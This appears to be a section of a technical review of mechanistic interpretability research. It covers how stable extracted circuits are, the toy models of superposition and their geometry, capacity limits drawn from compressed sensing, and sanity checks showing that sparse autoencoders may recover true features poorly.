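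They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer and component type. The two models had an index of 0.16, against 0.155 for random groups drawn in proportion to their scores. In another test, they extracted a circuit twice from the same model. The index was between 0.78 and 0.80, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77, so the high index is weak evidence that the procedure is reliable.

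Other findings held up better. Sheng and Fu compared models that had begun reinforcement learning from three different starting points and ranked them by the share of the network their circuits used. For each object, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention, although for the pruning graph it depended on the loss budget. Two circuits of the same size can have entirely different parts, so a stable ranking does not show that the extractions found the same circuits.

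A more informative comparison came from ablating the nodes in the core circuit for compound problems that were not in the circuits for the simple problems. In the sparse model, this reduced accuracy on compound problems from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the corresponding simple problems stayed at 99.5% or higher. The difference between the circuits predicted a difference in behaviour, which an overlap score alone cannot do.

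### The same task with other prompts

Even with the same method, the circuit found depends on the examples used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) compare finding a circuit to estimating a quantity from a sample. Patching an edge gives an exact effect for one pair of prompts, but researchers want the average effect over all prompts of that type, which they estimate from a limited dataset. They then apply a cutoff, so a small error in the average can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

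In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of edge scores from exact patching was often close to half their mean. With the gradient approximation that EAP-IG builds on, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To test how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, so each repeated some examples and left out over a third of the originals. Across three tasks and three models of up to about a billion parameters, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts instead gave 0.80. The circuits varied more in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

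Changing the method's settings had larger effects. On a task about comparing years, seven versions of the procedure produced circuits of 10 to 33 edges in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The smallest circuit had an overlap index of 0.086 with the most typical one, which works out to three shared edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so faithfulness could not be used to choose between them.

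The corresponding figure for the Mary task, 0.071, is less informative. It comes from comparing a circuit of six edges with one of nine that share one edge. More importantly, all seven Mary circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour can be expected to vary, and their variation is little evidence about circuits that do reproduce it.

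Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-uniqueness, where one behaviour has several valid circuits. Non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data, but instability may come from small samples or poor approximations, and better methods could reduce it.

The examples may also differ because the model handles them differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that a standard search would not reveal this. They searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one circuit, using a mix of addition problems and prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask what one box contains.

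| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, even though neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. It was mostly a combination of the two. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the boxes circuit and 2% to neither. A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that a circuit describes a single mechanism.

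Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, such as the Mary task with three people instead of two, or with letters instead of names. For 136 pairs of versions, they found a circuit for each version and tested it on the other. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the other version than that version's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

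In 43 pairs both circuits transferred, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, and 4 of them came from the Mary task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. A circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but not the other way round, which could mean that the longer problem uses the same mechanism plus some additional parts.

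Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the examples before searching for circuits. They scored every edge on each example, grouped examples with similar scores and found a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs with no transfer, this method largely separated the two versions without using their labels. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random, so it works best where the difference is large enough that a researcher might have noticed it anyway.

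### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against one source of variation, small changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, such as 0.6.
2. Run the search on what remains, and record which parts it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
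4. Certify a part as in the circuit if the search selects it with probability above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and as out if it rejects it with probability above τ. Leave undecided parts out of the circuit.

The theorem in the paper states that certified decisions hold for every dataset within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The radius is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

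With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives ⌊1.17⌋, so r is 1. A single edited example is missing from 60% of the reduced datasets, so it can change the outcome in at most 40% of them. A part that the search selected more than 95% of the time will therefore still be selected more than 55% of the time, which is a majority. Its selection rate could still fall below the 95% threshold, so a full rerun on the edited dataset could leave the part undecided. The sampling in step 3 adds a small uncertainty, so the results hold with 99.9% confidence.

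Anani and colleagues used a modest default radius of 1 for image classifiers, but larger datasets allow larger radii, up to 59 in their experiments. Certification also made circuits smaller. For the Mary task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, whereas the uncertified one needed 30%.

The guarantee doesn't cover a change of search method, ablation or granularity. EAP-IG and RelP could produce certified circuits for the same task that differ from each other. The guarantee also doesn't imply that a circuit is complete or that it describes one mechanism. If half the examples are addition problems and half are about boxes, the mixed circuit may well be stable under any single edit. Anani and colleagues warn against reading certified circuits as definitive accounts of a model.

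### Unstable circuits, or one mechanism described in several ways?

This variation may mean that circuits are unstable, and that a published circuit reflects the researcher's choices as much as the model. It could also mean that the model has one mechanism with many interchangeable connections, and that each search picks a different sample of them. A low Jaccard index is consistent with both explanations, so we can't distinguish between them by taking more measurements of overlap.

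Testing each circuit under the other's conditions can show whether the two are samples of one mechanism. If they are, the parts that only one circuit contains should be about as useful for the other circuit's prompts as for its own, but if the mechanisms differ, those parts should help only with their own circuit's prompts. The comparison also needs a case where the mechanisms are known to differ, to show that the test can detect a difference.

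Makou and colleagues ran both parts of this experiment. Their main task was copying, in which a Pythia model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and must predict D. They extracted circuits three times for each of four word-frequency ranges and three times for a mixture. To measure transfer, they started from the edges that all the circuits shared and added the edges found only with, say, rare words. They then divided the average gain in accuracy on the other kinds of words by the gain on rare words. A ratio of 1 means that the added edges help as much, on average, with other kinds of words as with rare ones.

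For the control, they trained small transformers on two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant "copy the word that followed this one earlier", and another meant "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table". In the six models they used, removing heads from the later layers damaged only copying, and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. So they knew before searching for circuits that the two rules relied on different parts.

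| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, different word frequencies | 0.37–0.76 | 0.81–0.97 |
| Subject-verb agreement, different word frequencies | 0.54–0.84 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Two different rules | 0.21 | −0.06 |

The ranges cover five Pythia models. The edges that seemed specific to rare words were nearly as useful for common ones, while edges specific to one rule were useless for the other. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three extractions for the same frequency range. But across the five models, circuits performed about as well on data from another extraction as on their own data.

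The comparison with Rai and colleagues shows why transfer is a better test than the index. In the largest Pythia model, circuits with an index of 0.37 were interchangeable. The versions of a task that failed to transfer in either direction had a higher median index, 0.45.

Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between rare and common words. At the layer where swapping worked best, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. This gives weaker support than it appears to, because in several models that layer was the last or close to the last, where the residual stream may mostly contain the answer. The swap therefore shows that the model represents its answers in the same format, but not that it reached them in the same way. The transfer test is more informative about the steps in between.

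Their test would miss differences between features inside a head, such as the name-specific latents in the Mary task, because the circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLP blocks. The test also varied only the data, not the search method. When they compared two search methods on copying, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, while circuits of equal size from ACDC, the edge-pruning search they used elsewhere, recovered 79 to 99%. Those EAP-IG circuits barely describe the behaviour, so there is no need to ask whether they describe the same mechanism as the ACDC circuits.

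Mahale used different search settings to find circuits for the Mary task, and the resulting circuits were almost uncorrelated in function. This is evidence against applying the one-mechanism reading everywhere. The circuits were still more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 compared with 0.42.

Both readings are right about some cases. Copying common and rare words appears to involve one mechanism that can be described in many ways, while some versions of the Mary task appear to involve different mechanisms. Where the methods differ, the evidence favours instability until someone shows that the resulting circuits can be substituted for each other.

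### What a paper needs to report

Sheng and Fu end with a list of details that a circuit study should state, and Méloux and colleagues add recommendations about stability. Together with the other experiments, they suggest that a reader who wants to compare a circuit with another needs to know:

- the exact model, and what counts as a node and an edge, including whether a head's queries and keys are separate nodes;
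- the scoring method, how it averages over examples and tokens, the cutoff, and the rule for ties;
- the ablation and the corrupted prompts, and whether the evaluation kept only the selected edges or every edge leaving a selected node;
- the prompts themselves, with faithfulness reported separately for each template or version of the task;
- how many heads, MLP blocks or latents the circuit contains, and the overlap that random circuits with the same composition would have;
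- how much the circuit changes when the search runs again on resampled data;
- what removing the circuit does to unrelated tasks.

If researchers also published the scores of all parts, not only the selected ones, others could apply their own cutoff and see which parts have tied scores.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. But Sheng and Fu found a case where random selections of the same size reached 0.77, so the margin over chance would be a better criterion than the index alone.

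Determining whether two circuits match may require a new experiment, even when both are fully documented. If they use the same units, a researcher can run each on the other's prompts with the same ablation. If one consists of attention heads and the other of latents, the researcher has to compare their predictions instead, for example by checking whether both imply that the same change to the model will switch its output from "Mary" to "John".

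One reason such checks are rare is the compute they require. Makou and colleagues' pipeline took about 736 hours of GPU time to find their 75 copying circuits, so 100 repetitions for every circuit would require a great deal more. Gradient methods take much less compute to repeat, since they score each example separately and a researcher can store the scores. By reusing stored results, Anani and colleagues completed 1,000 runs with about 2.4 times the compute of a single run.

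## What did the toy models of superposition show?

A dictionary with many more latents than dimensions makes most sense if networks store more features than they have dimensions. Researchers had already proposed this idea, called superposition, to explain why neurons are polysemantic, but as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network before their 2022 experiments. They demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

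### The experiment

The setup imagines a large network with one neuron for each feature, and asks whether a narrower network can hold the same information.

1. Generate an input x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is active with probability p, with a value uniform between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero.
2. Compress it to m numbers, h = Wx. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i.
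3. Reconstruct the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Output i is the dot product of h with Wᵢ, plus a constant bᵢ, with negative results set to zero.
4. Compute the loss, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and adjust W and b to reduce its average.

The network uses W both to compress and to reconstruct, so each feature i has an unambiguous direction, the column Wᵢ. The length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, and the dot products between columns measure how much features interfere with each other.

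In one experiment, 20 features had to fit into 5 dimensions, with importances of 0.7, 0.7², 0.7³ and so on. Elhage and colleagues first trained a linear version without the ReLU. Earlier theory shows that, for normally distributed inputs, the loss of such a network behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In a linear network, the overlap never costs less than the extra feature saves. The network therefore stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15, however sparse the data were.

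With the ReLU, the network still stored only as many features as it had dimensions when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store more. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At high sparsity, all features shared dimensions. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

The ReLU matters because it can remove interference. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. Before the ReLU, any other output j equals Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ, but it should be zero. If this sum is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, so negative interference causes no error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it lowers the outputs of active features too.

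### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The model can store them in opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is inactive, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values.

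Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². Both outputs are then off by the smaller of the two feature values. The square of that value averages 1/6 when the features are uniform on [0, 1], so the expected total squared error is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The other option is to store one feature exactly and always output the mean of the other, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4.

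| Chance p that a feature is active | Cost of opposite directions | Cost of dropping one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Giving two features opposite directions produces a lower loss than dropping one of them when p is below 4/7. Dropping a feature adds to the loss whenever that feature is active, whereas sharing the dimension adds to it only when both features are active, which becomes rare much faster as p falls. Without the ReLU, opposite directions would produce a loss of 2(p/3 − p²/4), twice that of dropping a feature, at any sparsity.

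### A sharp change between strategies

Elhage and colleagues used this two-feature network to map when superposition appears. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the chance of a feature being active from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each setting. The network dropped the second feature, stored both features in the one dimension, or dropped the first feature and stored only the second.

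The losses above explain the shape of the map. If the second feature has importance I, representing the two features in opposite directions gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second feature gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). At p = 0.5, using opposite directions gives the lowest loss only if I is between 2/3 and 3/2. At p = 0.1, it gives the lowest loss for any I from about 0.06 to 17, which covers the whole range that Elhage and colleagues tried.

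The best strategy switches abruptly where two of these loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. They found it hopeful because it suggests that a network could be entirely free of superposition under the right conditions.

However, the calculation compares only a few chosen solutions, not all possible weights. Elhage and colleagues published a comment by Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, who solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without the bias b. McGrath found that some of the changes are gradual, with the best weights moving smoothly as sparsity varies. He also found an extra regime, where both features are important and often active, in which both weights are about 1/√2. Each output is then the average of the two features. For equally important features, this gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and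 outputting its mean. A network without a bias can't output that mean, so its loss from dropping a feature is p/3, and averaging is better.

The map also depends on the activation function. Redwood Research repeated the experiments with other activation functions and got quite different diagrams. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a variant with a quadratic loss in which the condition for sharing is exact. Features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power, is above 3. For a feature that is active with probability p and uniform between −1 and 1 when active, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing requires p below 0.6. This is close to the threshold of 4/7 in the two-feature network, but other distributions would give other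 thresholds.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a D of 1. In an antipodal pair, meaning two features in opposite directions, the sum is 1 + 1, so each has a D of 1/2. Across many levels of sparsity, the values clustered at a few fractions:

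| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions can hold many such shapes, each in its own subspace at right angles to the rest, so features in different shapes don't interfere. Fifteen pentagons, for example, would store 75 features. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons spread out on a sphere, because the features also have to be far apart. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves, under an extra assumption, that the features must separate into groups with their own subspaces, and that each group covers its subspace evenly.

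The pentagon also shows how features in superposition interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions have a dot product of −0.81. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the ReLU removes the two negative signals, but the two neighbouring features each come out as 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would cancel these errors but reduce the correct output to 0.69. Longer directions, with the bias scaled to match, could bring that output back to 1, but a feature value of 0.5 would then come out as only 0.28. Trained networks balance these errors with a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

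Less uniform data distorted the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it. Once that feature was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the model stopped representing it, and the other four formed two antipodal pairs.

The geometry can be quite different even in related toy models. Shi, Li and colleagues report that the variant with a quadratic loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU network forms small shapes. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that they were partly specific to the toy model.

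### How many features fit?

Small shapes pack only a few features into each dimension. High-dimensional spaces can fit many more directions if the directions only have to be nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in m dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral 7B. A standard bound guarantees at least e^(mε²/4) directions with pairwise dot products no larger than ε. In 4,096 dimensions, that gives about 28,000 directions for an ε of 0.1, and more than 10¹⁷ for an ε of 0.2.

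These numbers overstate how many features a network can use, because interference adds up. If 100 features with random directions are active at once, each with a value of about 1, their combined interference along another direction is typically √(100/4,096), or 0.16, ten times that of a single feature. Even well-spaced features can't always be recovered. Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, are as spread out as they can be, and the ReLU network reconstructs any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. But Shi, Li and colleagues point out that if all three are equally active, no decoder can distinguish this from none being active, because the sum is zero in both cases.

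A tighter limit comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly zero list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. Recovering any list of n numbers with at most k nonzero entries requires at least some constant times k log(n/k) sums. Elhage and colleagues proved that the same lower bound applies to the width m of their network if the network reconstructs all such inputs accurately and W roughly preserves their lengths.

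If each feature is active with probability p, then k is about pn, and the limit on the number of features becomes a constant times m/(p log(1/p)). At a given sparsity, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the width, not exponentially. But the limit rises sharply as features become sparser. Leaving out the constant, it is about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001.

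Elhage and colleagues' network often ignores some features, so the theorem's conditions may not hold for it. *Emergent phases of superposition* is therefore useful evidence of what training does at a larger scale. Its networks had 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features with vectors of ordinary length and the rest with vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The share of features stored grew with the network's width, until at a critical width every feature was stored.

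That width grew roughly as k log(n/k), where k is the average number of active features, which agrees with compressed sensing. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives 265 dimensions, times a constant that depends on how much the active values vary. Below the critical width, adding dimensions reduced the loss only slowly. Well above it, doubling the width roughly halved the loss. The share of stored features rose continuously, without the jump found in the two-feature calculation. A theory that treats the interference as random noise predicted these trends well, even though it doesn't model geometric arrangements such as pentagons and tetrahedra.

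The limit also depends on how the features are read out. Shi, Li and colleagues compare decoders that have to work for every possible combination of k active features. With a single linear map, the required width grows almost with k², so doubling the number of active features requires about four times the width. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector require only about twice the width. The difference appears even with two on-off features stored as an antipodal pair. At p = 0.1, the ReLU decoder accounts for 89% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. A mediocre linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network has not stored a feature.

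### Computing absolute values

The networks so far only store and retrieve numbers. To find out whether a network can also calculate with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each input, now drawn from between −1 and 1. They moved the compression to a layer of neurons and allowed separate weights for input and output:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

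Two neurons can compute one absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution. Elhage and colleagues then used 100 features and 40 neurons, which can handle only 20 features this way.

When the features were always active, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was active with probability p = 0.1, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At p = 0.01, some neurons responded to one important feature and others to many unimportant ones, and at p = 0.001 all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

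Many neurons in the toy models had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from the main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those activations would conclude that the neuron had one meaning. The neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski later examined in Gemma 3 fit this pattern.

In one network, Elhage and colleagues worked out how two features, a and b, shared a neuron. The neuron computed something like ReLU(2a − b/2), and the network added half of its value to the output for a and twice its value to the output for b. If b is −1 and a is zero, the neuron's value is 0.5, so the output for b is correctly 1, and the output for a is wrong by only 0.25. If a is 1 and b is zero, the neuron's value is 2, so the output for a is correctly 1, but the output for b would be 4 without a second neuron. That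 neuron strongly suppresses the output for b whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero.

The parts of this small circuit are hard to interpret one at a time, because the second neuron makes sense only as a correction for the first. But absolute value is a very simple task. Each output depends on a single input, so the network never has to combine two features, as a language model must when it uses both "John" and "this name has appeared before". Elhage and colleagues left open which kinds of computation can work in superposition.

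### What the setup assumed

The results depend on several conditions that Elhage and colleagues built into the experiments.

The features in a toy model are known because each input number is a feature by definition, which avoids the difficulties of defining a feature. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the research company Conjecture trained an SAE on similar synthetic data with known features, and it recovered those features almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model, where they had no list of known features to check the results against, was inconclusive.

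The toy models assume that features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues justified this by pointing out that most words in a text don't refer to, for example, Martin Luther King. But the amount of superposition depends on exactly how rare and how important the features are, and they had no measurements of either for a real model.

Most of the toy-model experiments used features that occurred independently of each other, but in a few, some features always or never occurred together. The network placed features that always occurred together at right angles if it had enough dimensions and side by side if it didn't. When dimensions were very scarce, it stored only their sum. It tended to give features that never occurred together opposite directions.

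Text is full of such correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words in passages from the internet. They found that interference between correlated features can help. For example, if "Wall" and "Street" often occur together, partly aligning their directions would let each word strengthen the signal for the other, while the ReLU still suppresses false signals for absent words. According to Shi, Li and colleagues, some of these networks also formed clusters and rings like those in language models, such as the circle of weekdays. In realistic data, then, interference is not only noise that a network has to filter out.

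**The toy network only has to reconstruct its input.** Its loss penalizes errors in every feature's value, weighted by an importance that the experimenter sets. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so its loss doesn't directly reward making each feature recoverable.

**There is no attention,** and no residual stream that many layers share.

### What the authors expected to generalise

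Several outside researchers, including some at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt about what happens in the toy networks. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about extending the results to other models, but they thought that superposition was likely to generalise, along with the mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. They thought that a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, would "perhaps" generalise too. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such inputs more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker could change one feature's output by slightly changing many others that overlap with it.

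Elhage and colleagues called the geometry and the learning dynamics "much more uncertain". The learning dynamics include sudden jumps during training, when a feature's share of a dimension switches from one fraction to another and the loss drops. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models might consist of many such small jumps, but they didn't test this.

Elhage and colleagues' evidence for their more confident predictions came from neurons. Real networks, like the toy ones, often have neurons with one meaning and neurons with several (polysemantic neurons) in the same layer. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the proportion of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers. The toy model would explain this if later layers represent rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges, although Elhage and colleagues did not measure how rare the features were. They had also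 found that neurons in the first MLP block of transformers were extremely polysemantic, as they would expect if those neurons distinguish many rare uses of the same token.

These observations fit superposition but don't establish it, because polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. If two features have orthogonal directions at 45° to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. Shi, Li and colleagues also describe networks that had enough neurons for every feature, but where the random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training kept them there. To show that a language model uses superposition, researchers therefore need evidence about the directions of its features and how many it can recover, not only about what its neurons respond to.

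## Do language models store more features than they have dimensions?

Many researchers now assume superposition when they study language models, but Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". The most direct test would be to count the features a model stores. According to Shi, Li and colleagues, such a count has to specify a list of features, how much error to allow in recovering each one, and what kind of decoder may recover them. GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, would pass if someone could recover 1,000 listed features from one layer within the allowed error, provided that the features were not mixtures of one another. Shi, Li and colleagues found no such count for any of the trained networks in their survey.

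Language models probably have the capacity for superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that when only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer can store and a linear decoder can read out may grow exponentially with the layer's width. So far, there is only indirect evidence about whether trained models use this capacity.

### Millions of interpretable latents

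In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.

| Latents in the SAE | Share that never fired in 10 million tokens | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

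On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents had a recognisable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Changing a latent's activation could change the model's output in a way that fitted the latent's description.

Anthropic didn't publish the model's width, but language models typically have a few thousand dimensions, so each SAE had far more latents than the model had dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls results like this "direct empirical evidence" for superposition and argues that this many features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

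The argument depends on each latent being one of the model's features. But in the table, the number of latents in use rises with every increase in the SAE's size and shows no sign of levelling off, so at most one of the three figures could be the number of features in the model. Templeton and colleagues also started from the hypothesis of superposition, so they used a method that looks for more directions than dimensions. They acknowledge that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the latents capture what the model computes. Finding more directions than dimensions also doesn't show that the directions are nearly orthogonal, because they can form tight clusters.

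### SAEs on data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and average number of active latents. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, a few were common and most were rare, as seems true of language models.

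| | Equally common features | Mostly rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by three of the four SAE types | About 67% | About 71% |
| True features recovered by those three types | Almost none | 7–9% |
| True features recovered by the fourth type, TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

When most features were rare, the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. When all features were equally common, one of the three weaker types of SAE found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200.

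An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Subtracting the part of the vector along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this on the remainder, for twenty steps in total, would leave less than a tenth of the original squared length, even if none of the directions were correct.

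These results show that an SAE's latents can correspond poorly to the features underlying the activations, even when the SAE has the right number of latents. They are not evidence against superposition, which was present by construction, with 32 features per dimension.

The synthetic data may be harder than real activations because its features are more crowded. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of n is proportional to k log(n/k). For 20 active features out of 3,200, k log(n/k) is about 101, and the data had only 100 dimensions. For an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 160 active latents out of 73,728, it is about 980, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, since TopK recovered nearly all the equally common features from the same 100 dimensions.

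TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each input. Its success depends on choosing that number well, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another synthetic experiment with 128 true features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

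### Random directions on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where the true features are unknown, and compared them with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps its random initial direction, and training adjusts only when and how strongly it is active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
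- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.

One language model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. On this test of interpretability, trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the baselines reached 0.87, while guessing would score 0.5. When predicting properties such as a text's language from a single latent, trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines reached 0.69. When editing one fact about a city without changing others, trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines reached 0.73.

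The soft-frozen baseline usually came closest to the trained SAEs, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training has plenty of room to align the latents with real structure.

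The frozen decoder is a stricter comparison, and it did noticeably worse than a trained SAE on some measures. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE, and scored at most 0.62 on editing facts. But the two matched at predicting properties from single latents, where both scored 0.70. The learned directions therefore appear to capture something about the activations that single-latent prediction doesn't detect.

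The most informative baseline for superposition is the frozen encoder, in which random weights determined what each latent responded to. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. If the sample was representative, that is about 22,000 of the SAE's 73,728 latents, nearly ten times the number of dimensions. Having more interpretable latents than dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the model has that many features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a related check in which researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In several settings, the overall interpretability scores were similar to those for trained transformers, although a random transformer has not learned any features.

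Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the standard SAE benchmark, supports the criticism. Chanin checked whether scores stay the same when researchers repeat a test, improve as an SAE trains, and agree with the SAE's true quality on synthetic data. Two scores that measure the effect of deleting latents failed several of these checks. On one of them, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

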